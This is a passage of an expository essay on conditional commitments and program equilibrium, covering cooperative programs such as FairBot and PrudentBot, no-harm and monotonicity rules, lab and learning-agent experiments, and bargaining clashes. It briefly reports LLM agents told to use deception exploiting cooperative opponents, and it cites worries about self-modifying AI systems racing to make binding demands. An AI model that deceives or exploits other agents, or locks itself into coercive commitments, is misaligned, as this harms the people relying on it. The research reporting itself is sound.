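The other problem is that some agreements among three agents require harm, as an example from the same paper shows. Agents 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three agents 3 points, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Agent 1 can leave the others alone or transfer 3 points from one to the other without losing any itself.

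If agent 1 leaves agents 2 and 3 alone and they both defect, the payoffs are 0, 8 and 8. If they both cooperate, all three agents get 6. Cooper and colleagues' programs can sustain cooperation, because if agent 2 defects, agent 3 defects too and agent 1 takes 3 from agent 2, leaving it with 5. But in the restricted language, agents 2 and 3 would refuse to cooperate for 6, because they get 8 by default. Agent 1 would have to pay each of them at least 2, which would leave it with at most 2. As in the river example, the threat mainly determines who pays for the improvement.

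### The two rules applied to programs

The no-harm rule is easy to state for programs: the language removes Attack from the possible outputs. A program can then reason about its opponent in any way it likes, and the worst it can do is defect. (How to check for harmful actions in a richer setting is a harder question, which a later section takes up.)

The monotonicity rule concerns how a program responds to different opponents. One way to state it is that if opponent A cooperates in every case in which opponent B does, the program must cooperate with A at least as much as with B. The table shows how five programs act in the three-action game, ignoring the small probability ε in Oesterheld's programs and any limit on proof length.

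| Program | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against one that always attacks | Against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz's | Defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| FairBot | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Oesterheld's, cooperating or defecting | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Oesterheld's, copying | Cooperate | Defect | Attack | Cooperate |
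| PrudentBot | Defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

Only the copying program violates the no-harm rule. The monotonicity rule excludes both Tennenholtz's program and PrudentBot, because each cooperates with its own copy but defects against a program that cooperates with everyone.

Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take advantage of unconditional cooperators. It cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against a program that always cooperates, getting a payoff of 5 instead of 3.

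They defend defecting against unconditional cooperators with a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold might stay at home to avoid infecting others, while the virus "cooperates" by not making them sicker. Nobody would feel obliged to repay the virus by spreading it. Many things in the world act the same way whatever one does, and FairBot gives something up by cooperating with each of them and gets nothing in return. Unconditional cooperators can also help defectors survive, since a program that always defects gets 5 from each of them. The defence is weaker for a commitment language used by people, firms or states, because the unconditional cooperator then loses something that matters.

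The monotonicity rule may be less of a disadvantage than it seems when programs have limited computing power. A length-limited PrudentBot has to prove that another program's search for a proof will fail, which raises the open question from the Lean formalisation again. If such proofs don't fit within the limit, PrudentBot defects against all 14 programs that Duclaux and colleagues tested it against, including itself. Otherwise, it cooperates with four of the 14.

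A language designer could exclude PrudentBot, without comparing every pair of possible opponents, by restricting each program to what it can prove about the other's behaviour towards itself. Barasz and colleagues prove that such a program can't distinguish FairBot from an unconditional cooperator. If it provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with the unconditional cooperator, because it can prove that both cooperate with it. PrudentBot can distinguish them because it checks how the other program would treat a third program.

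Banning questions about third programs would also exclude TrollBot, another of their examples, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with unconditional defectors. TrollBot satisfies both rules because it never attacks and it rewards more cooperative programs, but it gives agents a reason to cooperate with defectors.

Even DupocBot fails the monotonicity rule if the rule refers to what programs actually do. In the eight-program library in Duclaux and colleagues' main analysis, CupodBot cooperates with every program that DupocBot cooperates with, but DupocBot cooperates with its own copy and defects against CupodBot. To allow DupocBot, the rule would have to count only cooperation that a program can prove within its limit. When the only choices are to cooperate or defect, Oesterheld's program doesn't need this change, because its chance of cooperating rises with the other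 program's chance of cooperating with it.

### Conditioning on actions or on programs

Commitment functions avoid much of this trouble. DupocBot and CupodBot both express the condition "cooperate exactly when the other cooperates", but as programs they produce mutual cooperation, mutual defection or exploitation, depending on the wording each agent uses. If they were written as commitment functions, they would be identical, and the mechanism would select cooperation for any pair because it takes the largest combination consistent with both.

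Oesterheld's program is closer to the mechanism. Its chain of simulations ends in cooperation, and each earlier program then responds to the one after it. The procedure for finding the largest combination also starts from full cooperation.

According to Bastianello and Ismail, Howard's 1971 book avoids circular conditions in another way, by letting only one agent at a time condition its action on the other's. Van der Hoek and colleagues let all agents do so and look for combinations of actions that satisfy everyone's conditions. Barasz and colleagues object that there may be several such combinations or none. Deciding whether one exists is also NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Monotone commitment functions don't have these problems.

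*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, by Heitzig and several colleagues, describes commitment functions as a specific class of programs in a program equilibrium. The comparison fits the legal form they propose, in which each country would pass a law containing its commitment function and would have to read the other countries' laws to find out what it must do.

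A commitment function responds only to what others contribute, so it can't distinguish an agent that cooperates conditionally from one that would cooperate anyway. This means it can't imitate PrudentBot. It also can't refuse to deal with an agent because of threats in that agent's commitments. Suppose Row cooperates with Column but has also committed to attack a third agent unless that agent gives in. If the third agent gives in, the attack never happens, and the only input to Column's function is Row's cooperation. A program could read the threat in Row's source code and withhold cooperation.

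This loss doesn't reduce the range of possible agreements in the games that Heitzig studies, since his first theorem requires only simple functions of the others' contributions. Programs that read each other can also discriminate between agents, which they can use to discourage threats or to exploit generous agents.

### When programs see only part of each other

Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that must decide without the other's full text. In their model, a program receives a signal that assigns a probability to each program it might be facing. It cooperates if the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with reaches a threshold, called its caution. A program with a caution of 0.8, for example, cooperates if that total is at least 80%.

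One of their theorems covers the case where both agents can always change what their program does without changing the signal. If the agents don't randomize over programs, they can then sustain only outcomes that are already equilibria of the game without programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. They compare this to testing a program on a fixed set of inputs, since the program can still behave differently on all the others. A punishment clause would not help, because punishment and withholding cooperation both depend on detecting a refusal to cooperate.

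Their experiments measure how much information cooperation requires. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Agents choose from eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, one that always cooperates and one that always defects.

With full information, the equilibria fall into three groups, in which mutual cooperation happens always, never or with probability 11/18. DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each agent chooses it with probability at least 1/9 in those equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs become more common if they earn more than average. Every simulated population ended up fully cooperative.

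They then varied the signal's transparency from 0 to 1 in 101 steps, for nine levels of caution and two kinds of signal. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. "Behavioural" signals make programs look similar if the programs act alike against the same opponents, and "syntactic" signals make them look similar if their code is similar.

| Signal | Caution | Lowest transparency with full cooperation |
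|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| Behavioural | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Behavioural | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Either | 1 | 1 |

The change at these thresholds is abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium exists and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycle without settling.

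The exact numbers depend on the choice of programs and payoffs, and on the open question of whether proofs that a search fails fit within the limit. Duclaux and colleagues assume they don't. If they do, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. The experiments also include no action worse than defecting, so they show that withholding cooperation can work with limited information, but not whether a harsher response would need less information.

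### Private information

Reading an agent's program may not reveal everything that matters to a deal. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that have private information, such as their military strength, and can choose to prove it to others. Each agent's commitment device determines both how the agent acts and who sees its private information, depending on the other agents' devices.

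A dispute between two countries over territory illustrates the problem. Country 1 proposes a division, and if country 2 rejects it, they go to war. Country 2 may be strong or weak, and only it knows which. It could admit inspectors to prove its strength, but they would also discover which of two locations is its weak point. Country 1 could then gain from a sneak attack there. Without the inspection, country 1 would have to guess the location, and it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a correct one.

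Suppose country 2 wins a war with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. The territory is worth 1 and war costs each side 0.1, so country 2 expects 0.7 from war if strong and 0.3 if weak. If country 1 thinks there is an 80% chance that country 2 is weak, its best proposal is to offer country 2 a share of 0.3. A weak country accepts, but a strong one fights, and country 1 then expects only 0.1. A hit on the weak point would cost country 2 another 0.2, so a strong country won't admit inspectors just to get a better proposal.

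With conditional disclosure, country 2 can choose to admit inspectors only if country 1 has committed not to attack the weak point and to give a strong country 0.8. A strong country then gets 0.8 instead of 0.7, and country 1 gets 0.2 instead of 0.1. A weak country still gets 0.3.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that devices like these can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each agent, whatever its private information, at least the lowest expected payoff the others could hold it to. If every agent submits the agreed device, they all share their information and carry out the plan. If one agent submits something else, the others share their information only with each other, then use the policy that is worst for the deviator. They have to keep the deviator uninformed because it could otherwise adapt its response and escape part of the punishment.

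In the example, the worst policy against country 2 includes a sneak attack on a location chosen at random. The attack would hit the weak point half the time and lower country 2's payoff by an average of 0.1, in addition to its losses from the war. Country 1 could use this threat to make a strong country accept 0.6, less than it would get without commitments.

The peaceful agreement doesn't need this threat. If country 2 refuses the inspection, country 1 can make its usual proposal of 0.3. If country 1 refuses the terms, country 2 can keep the inspectors out. Either way, both countries get what they would have had by default.

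The same substitution works in DiGiovanni and Clifton's proof, which uses punishment only to ensure that a deviator gets no more than it would under the agreement. If the other agents instead return to their default behaviour and keep their information to themselves, the deviator gets at most its default payoff, because the default is an equilibrium. Withholding can therefore sustain any agreement that gives every agent at least its default payoff, whatever its private information. The other agents don't have to share information with each other after a refusal, because each one's default behaviour depends only on what it already knows.

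DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct a program version, modelled on Oesterheld's, which discloses and cooperates if the others do. It sometimes discloses and cooperates regardless of what the others do, so a player who deviates can gain a little. If the chance of this at each step is 1%, the gain is at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game. The part of the program that punishes deviation is separate, so a designer could replace it with default behaviour.

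Handing over a program's code may also give away the private information. One proposal is to put copies of the agents in a secure box, where they can read each other's full code but can report only what the devices have agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to pass on anything else, the box deletes its contents.

Conditional disclosure can also hurt agents who benefit from others' ignorance. Suppose country 2 has only a 20% chance of being weak. Without an inspection, country 1 does best to offer it 0.7, so there is no war and a weak country gets as much as a strong one. Once inspections are safe, country 1 can offer 0.71 to any country that proves its strength. Strong countries agree to be inspected, so country 1 concludes that any country that refuses is weak and offers it 0.3. The weak country loses 0.4, and no war is avoided because there would have been none without inspections.

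The no-harm rule would stop country 1 from committing to the lower proposal in advance, but country 1 doesn't need to commit, since 0.3 is the best proposal to make to a country it believes is weak. The cartel example had the same problem, since refusing to negotiate also revealed something. A device could solve this by binding country 1 to keep offering 0.7 to any country that refuses inspection. But country 1 would have no reason to accept it, because it would get 0.3 from weak countries instead of 0.7.

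## Do people and learning agents reach cooperation this way?

An agreement can be an equilibrium without agents ever finding it. In most of the games discussed so far, offering nothing is also an equilibrium, and so are many wasteful agreements. Agents who start from the default therefore need a way to revise their commitments that leads to a better outcome.

### Answering offers with counteroffers

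Agents can also find the core by following the turn-taking rule in Heitzig's Theorem 3. They begin by offering nothing. Each in turn then picks its favourite outcome among those on offer and offers to accept anything at least as good for itself. An agent needs to know its own payoffs and the functions the others have submitted, but not the others' payoffs.

In the two-contributor example, agent i's payoff is 1.5 + aⱼ − aᵢ²/2. Agent 1 goes first. Agent 2 has offered nothing yet, so agent 1's best choice is the default, which gives it 1.5. Agent 1 then offers to accept any outcome that gives it at least 1.5, which means contributing up to √(2a₂) above its default if agent 2 contributes a₂ above its own. Agent 2 maximises its own payoff within that offer by choosing a₂ ≈ 0.79 and a₁ ≈ 1.26, which gives it 2.44 and leaves agent 1 with 1.5.

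To see why the result is always in the core, suppose that some group could do better on its own, with everyone else at the default. Each member had offered to accept anything at least as good as its favourite outcome, and the group's alternative is better than that for every member. So the alternative was already on offer when the last member of the group took its turn. That member would have picked it, or something it liked even more, so it could not gain by switching to it.

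The example also suggests why real agents might not follow the rule. Agent 1 accepted anything at least as good as the default, so agent 2 got the whole gain. Heitzig concedes that an agent who moves early will later realise it could have got more by offering less.

He therefore also considers agents who take turns in random order and submit a random mixture of this generous offer and the stricter canonical commitment. By Theorem 4, if the outcomes settle down, they almost surely settle in the core. Outside the core, some group could still improve on the outcome, so its members would sooner or later happen to make generous offers one after another, and the outcome would change again. The theorem doesn't show that the outcomes settle down. Heitzig writes in the abstract that simple learning dynamics converge to the core, but in the appendix he says that he could not prove convergence for this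 version and lists it as a conjecture.

Simulations support the conjecture in one case. Heitzig ran the process 100 times for the three-country climate game, with one country revising its law each year. All but a few runs came close to the core within 30 years.

### Why each agent makes two offers

In Oechssler's mechanism, every agent submits two statements each round of the form "I will contribute this much if the others contribute at least that much in total". The mechanism then randomly picks one of the outcomes that fit at least one statement from every agent. If there are none, everyone returns to the default.

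Suppose the two contributors have settled on 1.5 each, which gives both of them 1.875. They would each get 2 if both contributed 2. If agents could make only one statement, agent 1 would have to withdraw its offer of 1.5 in order to propose 2. Unless agent 2 made the same change in the same round, the agreement would collapse and both would get 1.5. With two statements, agent 1 can keep the old offer and add "2 if you contribute 2". Nothing happens until agent 2 adds a matching offer, and then the mechanism may select the better outcome. (In Heitzig's mechanism, a single commitment function can contain both offers.)

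After each round, the mechanism rewrites each agent's two statements to match the outcome and publishes only the rewritten versions. Once both agents contribute 2, their old offers of 1.5 are gone. An agent that then tries to contribute less brings back the default, which makes the attempt unattractive. Agents can still submit any statements they like in the next round.

Oechssler assumes that agents choose "unexploitable better responses". A better response leaves the agent at least as well off as it is now if the others repeat their published statements. It is unexploitable if no change in the others' statements could lead to an agreement worse for the agent than the current one.

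Suppose both agents contribute 1.5, and agent 1 adds an offer to contribute 2 if agent 2 contributes 1.6. This is a better response because agent 2 isn't offering 1.6, so the outcome stays the same. But agent 2 could then accept, which would leave agent 1 with 3.6 − 2 = 1.6 instead of 1.875. Agent 1's offer of 2 is unexploitable only if it asks for at least 1.875 in return. Making only unexploitable offers protects an agent from bad deals, but not from a breakdown, since the others can always withdraw their offers and return everyone to the default.

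The proof that such agents end up at Pareto-efficient outcomes has two steps. First, once the agents have an agreement that improves on the default, none of them will risk it for something worse, so any further change leaves everyone at least as well off. Second, from any inefficient outcome, there is some chance that all the agents propose the same improvement in the same round. Since there are finitely many possible contributions, this must eventually happen.

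"Eventually" could mean a long time. Suppose four agents each pick at random from 20 equally likely improvements, and their proposals have to match exactly. They would all pick the same one about once in 8,000 rounds. Oechssler acknowledges that the process may be slow in some games. One remedy he suggests for games where contributions are single amounts is to select the feasible outcome with the largest total instead of a random one.

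The theorem also assumes that agents are short-sighted and expect the others to repeat the published statements, even though they know the mechanism may have rewritten them. Oechssler calls this assumption new and crucial. He defends it by arguing that agents have nothing else to base their expectations on, because the mechanism keeps the original statements secret. He also cites experiments in which people in similar mechanisms responded mostly to what had just happened.

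Finally, an efficient outcome may still include free-riders. Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods*, discuss an example with five agents who each have 1 point to keep or contribute. Each point contributed gives every agent 0.4 points. Suppose three agents contribute on condition that at least three do. They get 1.2 each, while the two who keep their point get 2.2. If all five contributed, each would get 2, so the two free-riders would lose by joining. The outcome with three contributors is therefore Pareto-efficient, and Oechssler's agents could settle on it.

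### People in the laboratory

Gürdal and colleagues tested a simple conditional commitment with 96 students in Istanbul. The students played in fixed groups of four for ten rounds. In each round, everyone received 20 points and decided how many to put into a group project. Each point in the project gave every member 0.4 points. Each member ended the round with 20 points if nobody contributed and 32 if everyone contributed everything.

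Before each round, every student decided whether to consent to an agreement and how much to contribute if it failed. The agreement took effect only if all four students in a group consented. It committed each of them to contribute all 20 points in 12 of the groups and 10 points in the other 12.

| | Agreement to contribute 20 | Agreement to contribute 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff with an agreement | 32 | 26 |
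| Average payoff without one | 21.8 | 23.7 |
| Groups that agreed in more than half of the rounds | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Average contribution, as a share of the endowment | 75% or more from round 3 | Always below 50% |

About 80% of students consented in the first round of both versions, and the gap opened from the third round. Gürdal and colleagues attribute it to the full agreement being a strong equilibrium, meaning that no group of members can all gain by changing their choices together. Under the half agreement, all four members could do better by jointly contributing everything. That may be right, but the full agreement also gave each member twice the gain, 12 points instead of 6, which could explain the gap too. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

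Some students refused the half agreement but contributed more than 10 points, apparently to show the others that the group could do better. It didn't work, and their contributions declined over time. They could propose something better only by giving up the agreement on offer, which is the problem Oechssler's second statement is meant to solve.

The safest choice was to consent and to contribute nothing if the agreement failed. Only about 15% to 20% of students did this in the first round, but more than half did by the tenth. A student can sometimes do better by refusing to consent, so this isn't quite the dominant strategy that Gürdal and colleagues say it is. If the other three would contribute more than 30 points between them even without an agreement, a student who refuses and contributes nothing gets more than 32. A generous fall-back therefore gives others a reason to refuse, as it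 did when three agents promised to go ahead without the fourth. The students removed that reason as they learned to contribute nothing without an agreement.

None of the groups played without the agreement, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the commitments added. Contributions in such games usually start at a moderate level and decline over the rounds, in striking contrast to the results under the full agreement. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) made a more direct comparison. In their experiment, according to Gürdal and colleagues, people could promise to contribute if at least a chosen number of group members did so, and contribution rates were higher than with ordinary voluntary contributions. Members could value the project differently, and in some groups they didn't know how much it was worth to the others. As predicted, groups mostly settled on efficient outcomes.

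Oechssler lists several related experiments, including Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2022) and Casari, Ordaz Cuevas and Tavoni (2025). He says the second shows that the mechanism works in groups of up to 15. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) study a uniform common commitment for climate negotiations, like the one MacKay and his co-authors propose.

People may also take to conditional commitments because many already think this way. Fischbacher and colleagues (2001) asked participants how much they would contribute for different contributions by others, which is close to asking for a commitment function. Gürdal and colleagues report that a substantial fraction of these participants were conditional cooperators. A commitment device may mainly assure such people that others will do their part, and it may need to do less than the theory of purely selfish agents implies.

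Conditional commitments have had at least one trial outside the laboratory. Oechssler and Georg Weizsäcker organised a fundraiser for Ukraine called "Your Contribution Squared", which raised more than €60,000. Donors promised to give X euros if at least X people also promised to give at least X. For example, a promise of €100 took effect only if 100 people promised at least that much, for a total of at least €10,000. The fundraiser shows that people will make conditional commitments with their own money. But many donors might have given without any condition, and there was no ordinary appeal for comparison.

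### Programs that learn by trial and error

Early results with artificial agents were less encouraging. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, a 2023 climate proposal, tested reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and repeats those that bring higher rewards. The paper had to use the learning algorithm supplied by the organisers of a research competition.

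In their simplest test, two regions chose how much to cut emissions. The regions' combined payoff was 1.442 with no agreement and 1.496 at the optimum. The learning agents reached about 1.47, roughly half of the possible gain, even though each region only had to promise a 60% cut in return for an average cut of 60%. Results were mixed in a larger climate model with several kinds of action, and the authors chose not to use them as evidence.

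Sometimes the agents cut emissions by more than was good for them and couldn't learn to cut less. Because the mechanism selects the largest feasible combination, an agent that wants to contribute less must first add a smaller offer and then remove the larger one. Adding the smaller offer has no immediate effect, so this sequence is hard to learn by trial and error. Letting agents rank their offers, so that the mechanism would select combinations they preferred, helped somewhat with few agents but not with many, because one agent's poor ranking could push everyone's contributions too high. Making the agents altruistic early in training and gradually more selfish didn't significantly improve the final payoffs.

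They suspected that the way the agents learned was part of the problem. Each agent treated the others as part of a fixed environment, although the others were learning too. An agent that improves its offer gains nothing until another agent has learned to accept it, so the first agent may drop the offer too soon.

In the learning method of Zhu and colleagues, an agent adjusting its proposals takes into account how they will affect the others' decisions to commit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents learned to propose mutual cooperation and to commit to it. They also learned to defect almost every time somebody declined, although no rule required this. Agents that learned independently without a commitment device ended up defecting, as did agents that used a different learning method and could offer each other payments.

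The same method worked in a game where no single round offers a mutual gain. Each round, an agent can give up 1 point so that the other gets 2. The agents learned to commit to several rounds at a time and take turns giving up the point, so each gained half a point per round on average.

The agents also learned to contribute to a public good in groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10, and accepted more than 99% of joint proposals. Since one refusal cancels the plan, this is a better result than worries about holdouts would suggest. But during training, Zhu and colleagues penalised proposals that left any agent worse off than acting independently. This pushed the agents towards offers that others would accept, so the training partly solved their problem of choosing among equilibria. All the agents also used the same learning method, and none could use the most tempting way of holding out, which is to commit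 to staying out before the others make their proposals.

### Language models with contracts

Language models don't have to learn a game from scratch, because they can read its rules and reason about them. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other social dilemmas. When the models played once with no way to commit, they defected throughout, whether or not they used extended reasoning. The researchers then compared four changes to the games:

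- The same agents play repeatedly.
- Agents meet new partners each round and can see how those partners behaved before.
- Agents can hand their decision to a mediator, whose published plan depends on who else has done so.
- Agents can sign contracts that transfer payoffs between them depending on their actions.

Tewolde and colleagues found that mediators and contracts were the most effective at producing cooperation among capable models. A mediator can carry out a conditional commitment, for example by cooperating if everyone has delegated and defecting otherwise. Cooperation based on repetition fell sharply when agents kept meeting new partners. In simulated populations where successful models became more common, cooperation increased across all the mechanisms taken together, so it didn't depend on generosity that competition would remove. In most cases, the models' stated reasoning was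 at least partly about maximising their own payoff.

The researchers defined the mechanisms in that study, but *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) let the models negotiate the terms themselves. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a board of coloured squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for each leftover chip, and a player who doesn't reach it gets nothing. On some boards, Red can finish alone but Blue needs help.

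These boards resemble the river example. Suppose Red can finish with 10 chips left, for 70 points, while Blue needs Red to pay for one square. If Red pays, it finishes with 65 points and Blue with 75. Red has no reason to help unless Blue offers something in return, but Blue could promise Red 10 points when Blue reaches the goal. Red would then get 75 and Blue 65, instead of 70 and 0.

One of the contract types allows such transfers of points. Another commits a player to pay for particular squares, and a player who then can't pay scores zero. Like the deposits in the previous designs, this penalty isn't a punishment clause. If negotiations fail, the game goes on without a contract. Wyse and colleagues report that the models did poorly on the unequal boards without contracts, and that contracts can improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieves. Each model played only against a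 copy of itself, which may have made agreement easier.

Models can also commit through programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tested whether models could predict from a program's code if it would cooperate for ten rounds with one that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time with comments removed and class names hidden, and 84% with all the names in the code scrambled.

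They then had copies of one model, Kimi-K2, write programs that could read each other's code. Each program played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the agents could rewrite their programs after seeing the opponent's code and the results. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents took only moderate advantage of the cooperative ones.

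In a simulated evolution of the three types, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so which survives depends on the starting mix. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over from any starting mix.

This is weaker evidence for commitment through code than it may appear. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that the first version of the programs inspected the opponent's code most, and later versions did so much less. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved to simple strategies like tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Over ten rounds, an agent can reward cooperation and respond to defection without reading any code. A single-round game would be a better test of whether models can use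 transparency to commit.

### Would punishment clauses have helped?

Punishment clauses couldn't have added anything in the four games that Tewolde and colleagues use, because the default payoff already equals the minimax payoff. This is also true of the public-goods game that Gürdal and colleagues use and the Prisoner's Dilemma in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

These experiments are therefore fair tests of cooperation backed only by withholding, and their results support the restricted language. But they can't show what benefits are lost under the restriction or what harm it prevents. That would require a game with an action like Attack, and a comparison between a language that allows commitments to that action and one that doesn't. None of these experiments makes that comparison.

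The nearest evidence about punishment comes from public-goods experiments in which people can pay to reduce free-riders' payoffs. Gürdal and colleagues describe such sanctions as arguably the most successful way to raise contributions. They cite work by Ostrom and colleagues (1992) and by Fehr and Gächter (2000, 2002), in which punishment sustained high contributions whether or not people could build a reputation. In experiments by Gürerk and colleagues (2006, 2014), the great majority of participants chose a group with sanctions over one without them.

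But the groups without sanctions in these experiments had no binding commitments either. Their members could respond to a free-rider only by contributing less themselves, which also hurt those who had cooperated. Under a binding agreement, by contrast, everybody knows in advance that a refusal will cancel the deal. The experiments show that punishment works better than unenforced cooperation, but not that it works better than conditional commitments.

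These experiments also provide little evidence about extortion. Participants decided whether to punish after seeing what others had contributed, whereas an extortionist commits first and demands more than an equal share. People who punish free-riders at their own expense may be enforcing a norm of fairness, so their behaviour may not predict what they would do with a device that could make any threat credible.

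Experiments on rewards have a similar gap. Participants in Andreoni and Varian's experiment could offer payments but couldn't commit to harm each other, so the experiment didn't test whether people who can make both offers and threats would still choose offers.

The three-action game could provide a direct test. One set of pairs would be able to commit to any response, while the other could commit only to cooperating or defecting. Both sets could still attack without having committed to it. The test would have to record more than how often agents cooperate, because a successful threat can also produce mutual cooperation. It would also need to record how often one agent gets 5 and the other 0, how often agents carry out an attack, and how often they end at the default. With language models, the researchers could add Attack to an existing benchmark and compare a mediator that is allowed to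 use it with one that isn't.

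## What conflict remains over how to divide the gains?

A language without punishment clauses still lets agents bargain hard. The commitment "I will cooperate only if you give me most of the gain" satisfies the no-harm rule, because an agent that refuses gets its default payoff. By Heitzig's first theorem, agents can sustain any division, however lopsided, that leaves nobody below the default.

Suppose Row and Column can pay each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 6 in total if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, so they have a gain of 4 to divide. If both cooperate and Column pays Row 1.6, Row gets 4.6 and Column gets 1.4. Row has taken 90% of the gain, but Column still prefers 1.4 to 1, so this is an equilibrium. It is also in the core, since with two agents the core contains every efficient division that gives each at least the default payoff.

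### Incompatible demands

Suppose each agent commits to taking 60% of the gain. Row will cooperate only if Column cooperates and pays it 0.4, which would give Row 3.4 and Column 2.6. Column demands the same of Row. Neither has offered to pay, so both conditions fail and both agents get 1. They lose the entire 4-point gain even though their demands exceeded it by only 0.8.

If the language allows Attack, each agent can back its demand with a punishment clause. A clash then does much more damage, and the agents also have more to dispute, because a threat can push the other agent below its default.

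| | Demands backed by defecting | Demands backed by attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Range of payoffs an agent could get in an agreement | 1 to 5 | −3 to 9 |
| Each agent's payoff if demands clash | 1 | −3 |
| Total loss compared with cooperation | 4 | 12 |

The restriction limits the loss from a clash to the forgone gain, but it may make clashes more common because agents with less to lose have more reason to hold out. Suppose Row can either settle for 40%, which gives it 2.6, or insist on 60% and hope that Column gives way. If a clash leaves Row with 1, insisting is better when Row thinks the probability that Column will give way is above two thirds. If a clash leaves Row with −3, that probability has to be above 87.5%.

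A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, describes how two such systems could commit to incompatible demands. Each can bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may therefore commit before either learns of the other's demand.

Each system could instead promise to drop its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts this would work, because the other system could exploit the promise by demanding more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if Row will cooperate when Column pays 0.4 but also when Column insists on paying nothing, Column has no reason to pay. A waiting period before commitments become binding would have a similar weakness. The systems would discover the clash in time to withdraw, but each might wait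 for the other to withdraw first.

### Why it pays to move first

If Row commits to its demand first and Column knows this, Column gets 2.6 by accepting and 1 by refusing, so it accepts. It would also accept 1.4. Column could do the same to Row by committing first.

Heitzig states a general version of this result without proof. If agents each commit once, in an order that everyone knows, they reach the same outcome as under his turn-taking rule with the order reversed. In the two-contributor example, the agent that went last under that rule got the whole gain, so when each agent commits once, the first to commit gets 2.44 and the other gets its default payoff of 1.5.

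The order also matters a great deal in his three-country climate game. The table applies his result to two of the six possible orders.

| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 5.5 | 8.6 | 10 |
| Country 1 commits first, then 2, then 3 | 14.9 | 12 | 10 |
| Country 3 commits first, then 2, then 1 | 5.5 | 11.2 | 27 |

The last country to commit gets only its default payoff. The second country gets what it could have got from a deal with the last country alone, and the first country gets the rest. No country has threatened another with anything worse than the default.

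*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* acknowledges that countries with faster legislatures might gain an advantage by setting the agenda. It also warns that countries already cutting emissions unconditionally may do worse, because they have less left to offer. A country that expects negotiations therefore has some reason to hold back cuts it would otherwise make.

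Agents may also rush to commit before they understand the situation. Kokotajlo (2019) warns in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who choose purely by expected consequences can bring about disaster by committing too soon. He is especially concerned about advanced AI systems that can modify themselves. The worst result of such a race in the restricted language is losing the gains from cooperation, which can still be a disaster if the agents needed an agreement to avoid one.

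When everyone commits at the same time, no one can gain by committing first, but each party still has an incentive to demand too much. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, studies two players dividing a surplus. Each can stay flexible or pay a small cost to commit to a share. If only one commits, it gets that share and the other gets the rest. If both stay flexible, the status quo determines the division. If their commitments are incompatible, they lose the surplus.

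When the game is played only once, a player who commits always demands the whole surplus. Committing to its status quo share or less gains a player nothing, since it could stay flexible and avoid the cost of committing. But if both players commit to more than their status quo shares, their demands always clash. A moderate demand is therefore no safer than an extreme one, and the player gets less from it if the other stays flexible.

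In one kind of equilibrium, one player commits and takes everything while the other stays flexible. In another, both choose at random whether to commit. Suppose the status quo is an equal split, committing costs 5% of the surplus, and the players care only about their average shares. In the random equilibrium, each commits 90% of the time, so they clash 81% of the time. After costs, each gets 5% of the surplus on average, compared with 50% if neither could commit. If commitment costs only 1%, they clash about 96% of the time. Making commitments cheaper can therefore make bargaining worse, even when a failed negotiation does no further harm.

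Players who meet repeatedly may do better. In Pei's main model, each division becomes the status quo for the next round. If the players are patient and commitment reduces their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which both commit to half in almost every round. A player could avoid that small loss by staying flexible, but the other might then take everything, and that division would become the new status quo. Committing to half protects against this, a protection that players making a single deal don't have. The result shows that fair demands can last, but not that players will settle on them.

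### Refusing some unfair demands

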